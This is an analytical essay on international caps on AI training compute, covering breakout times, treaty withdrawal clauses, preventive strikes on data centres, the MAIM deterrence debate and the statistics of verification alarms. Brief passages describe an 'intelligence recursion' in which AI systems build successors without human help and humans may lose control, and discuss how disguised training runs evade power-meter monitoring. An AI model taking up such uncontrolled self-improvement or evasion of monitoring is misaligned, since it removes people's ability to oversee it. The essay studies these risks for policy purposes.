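In July 1914, Russia's preparations for war were enough to alarm Germany. Germany expected to fight both France and Russia, and planned to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia's slower army was ready. Each day that Russia mobilised without a German response made this plan less likely to work. Russia began preliminary measures on 26 July and ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. The next day Germany demanded that Russia stop, and on 1 August it declared war.

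Mobilisation also meant different things for the two countries. Russian troops could gather behind their own border and wait, and the Tsar promised the Kaiser that they would do nothing provocative while talks continued. The German plan required troops to seize the Belgian city of Liège within days, so Germany would invade almost as soon as it mobilised. Russia had to start early because it mobilised slowly, and this alarmed Germany, whose plan depended on speed. Under a compute cap, a country with fewer chips would have a similar reason to start preparing early, and a country with more chips might treat this as the start of a breakout.

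The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Timetable* (1969) that railway schedules had made statesmen lose control of the decision to go to war. The best-known evidence is from 1 August 1914, when the Kaiser briefly thought France might stay out and wanted to send the whole army east. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff, said nobody could improvise such a move.

Other evidence suggests that leaders had more freedom than this. A German railway general later wrote a book to show that the army could have turned east. On 29 July the Tsar cancelled a general mobilisation within hours of approving it, then approved it again the next day. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argued in 1990 that leaders knew a Russian general mobilisation would probably mean war, and that the Russians ordered it because they already thought war was almost unavoidable. On this view, the timetables mattered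 mainly once hope of peace had gone, which fits Fearon's doubts about 1914. Short training times may likewise matter mainly once governments stop expecting the cap to survive.

### When breakout is shorter than the notice period

Arms control treaties usually let a member withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must give notice and comply until the notice period ends. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required six. The delay gives other members time to persuade it to stay or prepare for its departure. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect.

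Advance notice of withdrawal works well if a country still has a long effort ahead of it when it leaves, but under a compute cap, breakout could take much less time than the notice period. The country that needs only 15 days to train once its preparations are finished is an example. If it gives three months' notice and complies until the end, its rivals have about 105 days from the announcement until the prohibited system exists. They can decide and respond in 30 days because they need no time for detection. If it starts training on the day it gives notice, they have only 15 days and respond two weeks too late. Inspectors could show whether the country was still complying, if it let them stay.

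Members could also use the notice period to prepare. Gathering chips and data would still be legal, so every member would spend those months doing it, and all of them would be at their shortest breakout times on the last day. If each member had to serve its own notice, a government that filed five days after its rival would be free to resume training five days later, a third of the length of a 15-day run. A nervous government would therefore have a reason to file early in a crisis, just in case. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, avoided this problem because one member's notice ended the treaty for everyone on the same date, two years later. Under that rule, a member could gain a head start only by cheating or by preparing better.

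*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends four months' notice for withdrawing from a compute cap. The figure comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to catch up and begins building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. The figure is reasonable for an outsider starting from an empty site, but it is little help in estimating how soon a member with a million chips already installed could resume training. The proposal would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up.

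Governments could still leave a treaty that gave them no right to withdraw, and one that felt trapped might cheat. Under an unusual compromise in the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, members can withdraw with 12 months' notice, but a member that is in an armed conflict when the notice runs out remains bound until the conflict ends. A similar rule would keep a compute cap in force when members had the strongest reasons to leave, but no country with nuclear weapons has signed the 2017 treaty.

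## Attacking a rival's data centres

A government that fears a rival's AI breakout can try to stop it by damaging the data centres it depends on, using covert sabotage, cyberattacks or missiles. No government has openly done this to another country's AI project, so predictions about such attacks rest on theories of preventive war, comparisons with cases such as attacks on nuclear programmes, and analysts' judgement.

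### When an attack would pay

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) sets out a framework for judging when leaders might start a preventive war over AGI. RAND published a later version, and Clark (2025) quotes its four variables in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 430*. The variables are the shift in power that leaders expect, how well preventive action would work, what losses it would bring, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

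The framework can be turned into a rough calculation. An attack pays if

stakes × chance the rival succeeds if left alone × chance the attack works × chance the delay changes the outcome > cost of attacking

Suppose the attacker would lose 50 units if its rival got the prohibited system first. The rival has a 50% chance of success if left alone, the attack has a 60% chance of working, and the resulting delay has a 50% chance of changing the outcome. Attacking then gains 7.5 units on average. Suppose also that the attacker would lose 5 units through sanctions and lost allies, plus 100 if the attack led to nuclear war. Attacking is worthwhile if the chance of nuclear war is below 2.5%.

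Here is what happens when one number in this invented example changes:

| Change | Average gain from attacking | Attack pays if the chance of nuclear war is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 2.5% |
| Stakes rise to 100, as bad as nuclear war | 15 | 10% |
| Rival is 90% likely to succeed if left alone | 13.5 | 8.5% |
| Delay is 90% likely to change the outcome | 13.5 | 8.5% |
| Attack is only 30% likely to work | 3.75 | Never |

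A leader who believed all of the second, third and fourth rows would accept a 44% chance of nuclear war. Few leaders would make this calculation, but it shows why Burdette and Demelash's framework depends so much on what leaders believe. According to the passages Clark quotes, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last.

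A government that believes conflict is inevitable will see less added risk in attacking. If it already sees a 20% chance of nuclear war, and attacking would raise that to 22%, the attack adds only two percentage points. The government also has more to fear from letting its rival gain power, because it expects the rival to use that power against it. A political crisis could therefore make an attack more attractive even if neither side's AI has changed.

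Even so, Burdette and Demelash think the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Both their working paper and the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, find that an attack is more likely from a country trying to keep a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly.

A country that already has AGI may have more reason to attack a rival's data centres than a country about to lose the race. The losing country seems to have more to fear, but it would have to attack a stronger opponent on the basis of a prediction. The country with AGI knows what its system can do, may be able to use it in the attack, and can see its advantage shrinking as the rival catches up. The danger would therefore continue after a breakout succeeded. If one party to a compute cap agreement finished a prohibited system, it might attack the other parties'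 data centres to stop them from doing the same, much as Schelling expected the winner of a rearmament race to bomb its rivals' laboratories.

### How a short breakout changes the calculation

The delay an attack causes depends on how long the breakout would have taken. If a training run would last T days and an attack at the start destroys a share f of the chips, the remaining chips need T ÷ (1 − f) days. The delay is therefore

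T × f ÷ (1 − f)

The table applies this to the 5×10²⁶ FLOP run used earlier, assuming that the victim neither repairs nor replaces any chips:

| Share of chips destroyed | Delay to a 145-day run (100,000 chips) | Delay to a 15-day run (1,000,000 chips) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 145 days | 15 days |
| 90% | 3.6 years | 130 days |
| 99% | Decades | 3.9 years |

Destroying half of the chips doubles the length of either run, but that adds nearly five months in one case and about two weeks in the other. An attacker has to destroy nearly all of a country's chips to delay it by several months if its breakout time is short. An attack on that scale is more likely to fail and would look more like the start of a general war, which raises the chance of retaliation. In this respect, a short breakout time makes attacking less attractive.

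The time left to decide has the opposite effect. In the basic example, suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1%, which makes the expected harm from attacking 6. Attacking today is worth 1.5 on average. If the government could wait for proof, it would avoid a pointless attack in the half of cases where the rival was not going to succeed, and gain 9 in the other half. Waiting is worth 4.5 on average if the attack is still possible when the proof arrives. If the chance of that is less than one in three, attacking today is better. Gathering evidence for a month would leave plenty of time to stop a 145-day breakout, but a 15-day breakout would be over by then.

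A short breakout time could also raise or lower the stakes. If both countries have a million chips, the follower could finish its system 15 days after starting, so the leader's monopoly might last only a few weeks. The stakes would still be high if the leader could use those weeks to extend its lead or disable the follower's data centres.

A compute cap could make an attack more likely to succeed by leaving fewer and better-known targets, especially if members gathered their chips at a few sites to save on inspections. If a rival could reliably destroy nearly all of a country's chips in one attack, the remaining 1% or 10% in the table would no longer protect that country. The cap would be safer in this respect if members declared their sites but kept their chips spread across many of them, though inspectors would have more work.

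### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists think that the threat of attack could prevent a race to superintelligence. In early 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance, and that capable states would threaten to sabotage any project that seemed to endanger their survival. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

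Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument and answer its critics. They argue that a country with sole control of superintelligence could invent new weapons faster than anyone else and might neutralise its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and that nobody could trust it to hold back. They think the most likely route to such dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and each generation builds the next. Humans might lose control of the result, so even the country's allies would have reason to want it stopped.

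They also think AI projects are vulnerable. Frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be easily built underground, most laboratories have weak security, and the supply chains for advanced chips are fragile. A government could fix these problems, but this would slow its own AI development.

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to plan how they threaten sabotage rather than improvise. They propose that rivals discuss which activities they consider intolerable, respond to violations in steps, and avoid hardening data centres in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Inspections could gradually replace spying. They expect rivals to reject a voluntary halt unless each can detect violations and disable the projects responsible, so they see the threat of sabotage as a route to agreements like a compute cap.

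Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM involves acting before the rival has attacked anyone, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from building a bomb. They call this preemption, although sabotaging a project that is months from completion would be closer to a preventive attack. The comparison has also become weaker since they made it in September 2025. Bombing lengthened the time Iran would need to build a weapon, but it also left inspectors unable to see the programme, and MAIM depends on rivals being able to see each other's projects.

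Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they should. Using the example of China responding to an American project, Delaney says the prediction requires three things. First, China must expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence, which Delaney considers 70% likely. If so, China must then attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months (60%). Finally, the United States must back down instead of risking a world war (60%). Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

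The same figures imply a 42% chance that China attacks and a 17% chance that it attacks and the United States doesn't back down. The 17% deserves as much attention as the 25%, because it covers the cases in which deterrence fails and the conflict may grow. Delaney's 42% may be consistent with Burdette and Demelash's low probability of war, since it includes cyberattacks and covert sabotage, many of which would stop short of war. But Delaney's figures are all one analyst's judgements about a situation that has never occurred.

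### Where to draw the line

Critics have asked what would trigger an attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* finds no obvious threshold. Delaney points out that a country could enlarge its training runs little by little, without any single increase seeming worth a war. Even an intelligence recursion would probably begin gradually, with AI systems taking over one research task after another.

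Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a large fleet of AI systems designing its successors without human help would clearly cross the line, and that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Small acts of sabotage could also show a rival where the line is.

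This argument is persuasive when events move slowly. But David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months or years according to most projections, and that if it were faster, states could set an earlier threshold for acting, with a wider safety margin.

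A compute cap would set an earlier, numerical threshold for responding. But responding in steps uses up the response margin. If detection takes 30 days, and a private warning, covert sabotage and an open cyberattack take ten days each, the government would not use force until 45 days after a 15-day breakout had ended. It would have to skip the gentler steps or start them while its rival was still complying.

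The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues faces the same difficulty. It provides for "Protective Actions" against a state that is developing superintelligence, including narrowly targeted airstrikes. Similar agreements often leave such threats unstated, but Scher and colleagues think that stating them strengthens deterrence and allows rules against misuse. The treaty allows force only as a last resort, after diplomacy has failed, and requires it to stop once the threat is gone. These limits are sensible, and a rival might accept an attack more readily if it had signed a treaty that allowed it. But with a breakout time of two weeks, there would be hardly any time to try diplomacy first.

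### Seeing what a rival is doing

A threat to sabotage dangerous projects depends on good intelligence about them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to follow each other's progress than MAIM assumes. An observer outside a data centre can tell little about what its chips are computing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a scenario in which a country begins hiding its most advanced work and a rival wrongly concludes that the work is going on in a particular data centre. The rival might then fire missiles at the data centre to keep its threat credible, and risk nuclear escalation.

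Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous but deny that MAIM causes it. They argue that any race to superintelligence would leave rivals unsure of each other's progress, and that MAIM at least gives states a reason to accept inspections. They also think intelligence agencies will watch rivals' AI projects closely in any case. Delaney finds this plausible for China, partly because American developers probably can't keep their work secret from a determined government. But influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so China might have good information and still misinterpret it.

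The reply is right about the source of the uncertainty, but it is weaker as a defence of the policy, because an uncertain government that has promised to attack is more dangerous than one that hasn't. Leaders also have to keep such a promise sometimes if others are to go on believing it, which pressures them to act on evidence they would otherwise set aside.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a study of preventive attacks on AI programmes, observes that uncertainty about what AGI would mean could make the pressure to attack especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks to counter a vague and distant danger. A short breakout time weakens this restraint because the danger no longer seems distant.

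### Whether an attack would work

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It describes a scattered industry, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja describe a few enormous, exposed data centres. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a country can have hundreds of AI facilities and still train its most advanced model in only a few of them.

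The effect of an attack depends largely on how quickly the work could move elsewhere. Delaney notes that a country might continue in hardened underground sites or spread its training across many locations, but that preparing for this would take time and money, which could let the rival catch up. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that better chips, better algorithms and improvements in distributed training will eventually make large data centres unnecessary. If so, the threat of sabotage would delay a country's work at first but gradually become less effective.

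Hendrycks and Khoja claim only that MAIM needs to hold for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement. A compute cap with limits on research might keep data centres necessary for longer. It would also make them easier to find, so the objection that targets are too scattered is stronger under open racing than under a cap. With or without a cap, an attacker would have to worry about the chips it missed, particularly if the victim could complete a run with only a small share of its chips.

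### Whether the threat would deter anyone

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), an early evaluation of the MAIM proposal, argues that even a believable threat of sabotage might not stop a country from pursuing superintelligence. The country would lose its project whether it gave it up or was attacked, so the threat adds little reason not to try. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this argument, and Abecassis made a similar objection.

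Suppose a government values success at 100, giving up at 0, and having its project destroyed at −10. It will go ahead unless it thinks sabotage is at least 91% likely to succeed. Very few covert operations are that reliable. If the attack also brought other losses that lowered the value of the last outcome to −100, a 50% chance of successful sabotage would be enough to deter the government.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a rival keeps racing. The rival might avoid the most dangerous research methods if it knew they were the most likely to provoke sabotage, and it would have to spend money on protection. If it ignored warnings and refused inspections, others would learn how determined it was. They also doubt that a state would pursue dominance at all costs against such resistance. Their reply concedes a good deal, because slowing a race and revealing intentions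 is a more modest goal than preventing the race.

Rehman and colleagues' objection is weaker under a cap, because complying then brings a benefit. If the government values the cap at 40 instead of 0, a 55% chance of sabotage is enough to deter it from breaking out. So the threat of sabotage and a cap that members value could support each other. But in a crisis, a government that expects the cap to collapse would value it at close to nothing, and the chance of sabotage needed to deter it would rise back towards 91%.

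The attacker must also be willing to carry out its threat against a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless activity, particularly while policymakers dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Delaney adds that each side would fear retaliation. He also argues that American leaders might think a Chinese threat was a bluff, because China has issued many "final warnings" that had little consequence.

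Wildeford and Delaney questioned whether states could reliably retaliate under MAIM or identify who was behind an act of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can disable a project even if no one knows who did it. Anonymity does make sabotage less risky for the attacker. But during a confrontation, the victim of an unexplained failure would probably suspect its opponent, and might retaliate against the wrong country or in response to an accident.

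Rehman and colleagues also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think this reverses the roles of aggressor and defender, because the country seeking total dominance is threatening everyone else. They expect international norms to change as governments grasp the danger. Governments may well come to see a bid for superintelligence as aggression, but a crisis could happen first, and a government whose data centres had just exploded would be unlikely to agree that it was the aggressor.

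### Would superintelligence cancel nuclear deterrence?

The strongest reason to attack is the fear that a rival's AI would make its owner immune to nuclear retaliation. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that this fear is largely mistaken. To disarm a nuclear power safely, an attacker would have to find and destroy virtually all of its weapons or intercept the rest. The defender could use decoys, move its forces unpredictably, disconnect command systems from outside networks and develop other ways to deliver its warheads. The attacker also could never test its plan under realistic conditions.

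If a country had 600 warheads and an AI-designed attack and defence together stopped 99% of them, six would still get through. Fearon concludes that even a state that gained a huge economic and conventional military lead from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He worries more that AGI could help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction or turn societies against themselves.

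If Fearon is right, the case for attacking data centres is weaker. Less is at stake because the rival can't use its AI to conquer a country that has a secure nuclear force, and retaliation remains as dangerous as ever. Nuclear weapons would not protect a country from falling far behind economically or from losing influence abroad, but leaders have rarely risked nuclear war over losses of that kind.

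Karl Mueller replies in the same collection that stability depends on what decision-makers believe. A government that expected its rival to become capable of a disarming strike might attack, even if AI could never make such a strike possible. Miles Brundage, also in the collection, warns of an "imperative to strike first". A government with this fear also has a reason to act early, because its nuclear weapons still discourage retaliation today and it thinks they won't once the rival's system is complete.

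Rendall and colleagues think leaders might accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if they faced a rival about to gain a decisive advantage. They think this is especially likely if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself at great speed. Fearon's technical argument could still influence leaders, because their beliefs come partly from their advisers, but it would have to convince them before the crisis. A president who first heard it with two weeks left would also hear from people who disagreed, and neither side could prove its case.

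*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which Jacob Stokes wrote for the Center for a New American Security, gives another reason to think the stakes may be smaller than governments fear. A country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, which could take time or fail. It would succeed only where the system could do useful work at a lower cost than the alternatives. But Stokes also expects leaders to face difficult choices when one country is close to AGI or alone in having it, and warns that the race could increase the risk of military conflict.

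Stokes recommends that the United States run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The exercise might just as well persuade officials that no intervention would work, but it is easy to read as a plan for an attack because some press coverage presented the study's ideas as options for action against China. The CNAS study also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, along with diplomatic channels with China that would cover AGI. Chinese officials who read that the United States was rehearsing an intervention might reasonably take the rehearsal more seriously than the diplomacy.

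### The strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

In early March 2026, days after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Amazon said that drones hit two facilities in the United Arab Emirates directly and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it too. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power, and water from firefighting caused further damage. Amazon expected a long recovery and advised customers to move their work to other regions.

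These were wartime attacks on an enemy's commercial partner. The data centres rented computing power to businesses and public bodies, and nothing suggests that Iran was trying to delay an AI project. The strikes are therefore weak evidence of whether a government would start a war to prevent a breakout. But they show that a country with no hope of matching the United States in AI could disable large data centres with conventional weapons, at least those within easy reach of its drones.

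They may also have weakened a restraint. According to Delaney, one reason to doubt that China would attack is that physical strikes on civilian AI projects are far outside normal behaviour between states. Delaney adds that attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if a war over Taiwan had already started. Under a compute cap, data centres might therefore be in most danger once fighting has begun over something else, because each government would have less to lose by attacking and more reason to suspect that its rival had stopped complying.

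## How ambiguous evidence leads to false accusations

A government that suspects its rival of breaking a compute cap will seldom have proof. It is more likely to have an odd power reading, a satellite photograph or a gap in a list of chips, any of which could have an innocent explanation. If the breakout time is short, the government may not have time to find out whether its rival is cheating.

### Lawful work that looks like cheating

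*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that a cluster's power draw might help inspectors tell whether its chips are running existing models or training new ones. In a large training run, thousands of chips repeatedly compute together and pause to exchange results, about once a second, which makes the building's power use rise and fall in the same rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) present a test that detects this rhythm with a meter outside the operator's control. On simulated data, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

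The test detects a rhythm, though, that other work can also produce. Kimpson and colleagues mention heavily loaded servers that only process users' prompts, large batches of model evaluations, and repetitive calculations unrelated to AI. A government that used its permitted models heavily in a crisis, for example to sort intelligence reports, might produce the pattern its rival was watching for. Small training runs that the cap allows would also produce it, and the meter can't easily measure a run's size.

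New power supplies are just as hard to interpret. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips draws about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), so a new power station might be intended for a large cluster. But *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that a steady load of 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, could also come from a cryptocurrency mine, a smelter, a paper mill or a chemical plant. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. Satellite photographs narrow the search, because large data centres have distinctive cooling equipment, but they can't show what the chips inside are computing.

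Chip records have gaps too. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which researchers had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Many of the rest probably have ordinary owners, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for. In the earlier example, a million chips could finish a prohibited run in 15 days. One government is very unlikely to have all the missing chips in one place, but sales records alone can't rule it out.

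Secret military computing may be the hardest case. A government might keep inspectors out of a data centre because it uses permitted models there to plan operations or design weapons. From outside, the site would look like one hiding a breakout. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires members to declare all but the smallest groups of chips. If the cap had a similar rule, an undeclared military site would be a real violation, but it wouldn't mean that anyone was training a prohibited model.

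Arms control negotiators have had to distinguish banned weapons from similar permitted ones before. The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range, including the Soviet SS-20, but allowed the longer-range SS-25. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* explains that the two missiles had identical first stages. The negotiators agreed on a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. This worked because the missiles differed in a way that a sensor could measure, whereas a permitted training run and a prohibited one may differ only in how long they continue.

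### Why inspectors may not be able to settle the matter

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that limits on a technology are harder to agree on when outsiders can't tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and when the armed forces and the economy depend on it deeply. Inspectors need close access if the uses look alike, and that access exposes many other secrets if the technology is widely used. Vaynman and Volpe place AI among the technologies with both problems, which they say fall into a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear power has only the first problem, because an inspector who visits a reactor learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

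Their argument applies best to limits on what AI models may be or do, since inspectors would have to examine algorithms and training data. A compute cap limits something more visible. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) places large computing clusters somewhere between missile silos, which are easy to recognise, and biotechnology, where the same tank might hold beer, vaccine or a biological weapon. A cluster is a conspicuous industrial site, but it may serve companies, scientists and intelligence agencies at once. Inspectors would probably find it easier to locate a cluster than to agree on what it was doing.

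*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models this problem mathematically, with one state that might secretly arm and another that can monitor it. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather use the information to attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. The paper shows that if monitoring revealed nothing of value beyond whether the state was arming, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting cheating was. In the model, the main obstacle is the other secrets that inspectors would see.

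Suppose a state would cheat unless inspectors had at least an 80% chance of catching it, but would feel too exposed if they had enough access to catch it 90% of the time. Access that gave inspectors a chance between 80% and 90% would work. If breakout time then shortened, a cheating state would be more likely to break out before anyone reacted, so inspectors might need a 95% chance of catching it. No level of access would then both deter the state and be acceptable to it.

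A state can refuse inspectors for reasons unrelated to cheating. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its armed forces partly because they would have shown how weak those forces were. The minister in charge of the navy worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". A government with fewer working chips than its rivals believed might refuse inspectors for the same reason.

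Daley warns that in AI these problems could make each other worse. Better analysis helps inspectors detect a prohibited run, but it also lets them work out a laboratory's schedule or a country's computing reserves from harmless-looking records, perhaps years after collecting them. A state that fears this will share less, so its rival will have more doubts and a reason to demand more access. Daley is describing a weaker agreement, under which states would declare large training runs and let others monitor them. A cap would raise the stakes of each unanswered question, so the pressure for access would probably be greater.

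Daley also warns that no instrument can determine how much verification is enough. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, while Washington asked for seven. Scientists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and both numbers were political rather than scientific judgements about how much doubt a government could accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Opponents of an agreement can treat any remaining doubt as proof that nobody can verify it.

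### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is cheating. Its monitoring system raises an alarm 90% of the time if the rival is cheating and 10% of the time if the rival is complying. After an alarm, the chance of cheating is about 32%, though many people would guess about 90%.

To see why it is much lower, imagine the same situation 20,000 times. The rival is cheating in 1,000 cases and complying in 19,000. The table shows how many cases remain after one, two or three independent checks have all raised alarms:

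| Alarms so far | Cheating | Complying | Chance of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 19,000 | 5% |
| One | 900 | 1,900 | 32% |
| Two | 810 | 190 | 81% |
| Three | 729 | 19 | 97% |

Most single alarms are false because compliance is much more common than cheating. Each further alarm multiplies the odds of cheating by nine, the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate.

A second alarm is strong additional evidence only if the alarms are independent. Suppose a large batch of model evaluations sets off one power meter. A second meter on the same building would probably react to the same work. If it repeated 80% of the first meter's false alarms, instead of 10%, two alarms would mean a 35% chance of cheating instead of 81%, and the second alarm would add almost no evidence to the first.

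The test that Kimpson and colleagues designed could do much better than this invented system. Using a full day of readings, it caught 87% of runs that used the best disguise they tried, with a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%. With a 5% starting estimate of cheating, an alarm would raise the probability to 98%. But the false-alarm rate comes from a simulation of compliant data centres. If 5% of real compliant centres were doing lawful work that always set off the test, the probability of cheating after an alarm would be only 47%. Repeating the test the next day wouldn't help, because the same work would set it off again.

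The starting estimate also matters a great deal, and it is usually the part with the least evidence behind it:

| Estimate before the check | After an alarm | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 90% | 99% | 50% |

Two governments could see the same alarm and reach opposite conclusions in good faith. One government could also change its mind between a quiet year and a crisis without learning anything new about its rival's data centres. Some people start with strong suspicions, near the bottom of the table. A commentary published by NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute, says that China favours international limits on AI because "Beijing intends to cheat". A reader who is 90% sure of this would still be 50% sure after a clean inspection.

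### When to act on an alarm

How sure a government should be depends on the cost of each possible mistake. Let p be the chance that the rival is cheating, F the cost of a false accusation and M the cost of missing a real violation. Acting costs (1 − p)F on average, because it is a mistake only if the rival is complying. Doing nothing costs pM. The government should act if pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

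p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a false accusation is nine times as harmful as a missed violation, the threshold for accusing is 90%. Two alarms raise the probability of a violation to only 81%, so the government needs three. If a missed violation is four times as harmful as a false accusation, the threshold is 20% and one alarm is enough. In that case, 68% of the government's accusations will be false even though it is following the rule.

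In the 20,000 cases above, acting on one alarm instead of waiting for three catches 171 more cheats but falsely accuses 1,881 more honest states, or 11 for each additional cheat caught.

Breakout time limits how many checks a government can make. If each check takes a month and a breakout takes two, the third result arrives too late. A government that wants to be 90% sure of cheating before it acts can't reach that threshold in time, so it must either act on weaker evidence or risk letting its rival finish. The second result arrives on the day the breakout ends, so a government that also needs time to respond has to decide after one alarm, when the chance of cheating is 32%. Running several checks at once would help if the same lawful work didn't trigger them all.

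A short breakout time also tends to raise M, which lowers the threshold, as in Schelling's game. F depends on how the government acts on its suspicion. Asking for an explanation does so little harm that it makes sense even if the suspicion is only 5% likely to be right, while bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country might not make sense at 95%. A government can therefore start by asking questions while its estimate is low, if the breakout time is long enough.

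### How suspicion distorts the evidence

Real governments don't follow this arithmetic. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) observes that the more dangerous a technology could be, the harder governments find it to ignore worst cases. Analysts may also feel safer if they round every doubtful number towards danger. Suppose one analyst raises the starting estimate from 5% to 15%, to be careful, and a colleague assumes a false-alarm rate of 5% instead of 10%. One alarm now seems to mean a 76% chance of cheating instead of 32%. Each change looks reasonable by itself, and the minister who reads the final figure may not know about either one.

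Suspicious people also misread the lack of an alarm. In the example, it should lower the estimate from 5% to 0.6%. An analyst who thinks the rival is very good at hiding can reasonably lower the estimate by less, or leave it at 5%, but would be wrong to raise it by treating silence as a sign of skilful concealment. If an alarm and the lack of one both count as evidence of guilt, the rival can't show that it is innocent.

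Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks this kind of doubt is more dangerous than AGI itself. She expects the risk of miscalculation to be greatest during a long period before AGI arrives, when states can't tell how far their rivals have got, and suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. A cap would lengthen that period, but it would also bring inspections, which states in an ordinary race would have little reason to accept.

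Some accusations are deliberate. A government that already wants to leave a cap may welcome an ambiguous reading, because it can blame its rival for ending the agreement. A false accusation then does it little harm, so F and the threshold are both close to zero. Daley points out that such a government needn't invent anything. For example, American opponents of a test ban stressed a real technique for muffling underground explosions and assumed that it would be easy to use, while supporters stressed how hard it would be.

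### Accusations that proved false or doubtful

In the 1970s refugees from Laos began describing aircraft that dropped a yellow substance, which made people ill and sometimes killed them. In September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical weapons in Southeast Asia, and said the United States had physical evidence of fungal toxins. This evidence came from a single sample of leaf and stem. British and US Army laboratories later tested many more samples and could not confirm the result. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues found that the yellow spots consisted largely of digested pollen. They concluded that the spots were bee droppings, and in 1984 they saw swarms of wild bees in Thailand produce showers of similar spots.

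The United States never withdrew the charge, and a few people still defend it. The refugees may well have suffered attacks of some other kind, but the evidence for toxin weapons was very weak. Haig could have waited before speaking, since the reports were already several years old and no treaty deadline or breakout was approaching. Governments don't always use the time they have to check the evidence, so more time would not prevent every false accusation.

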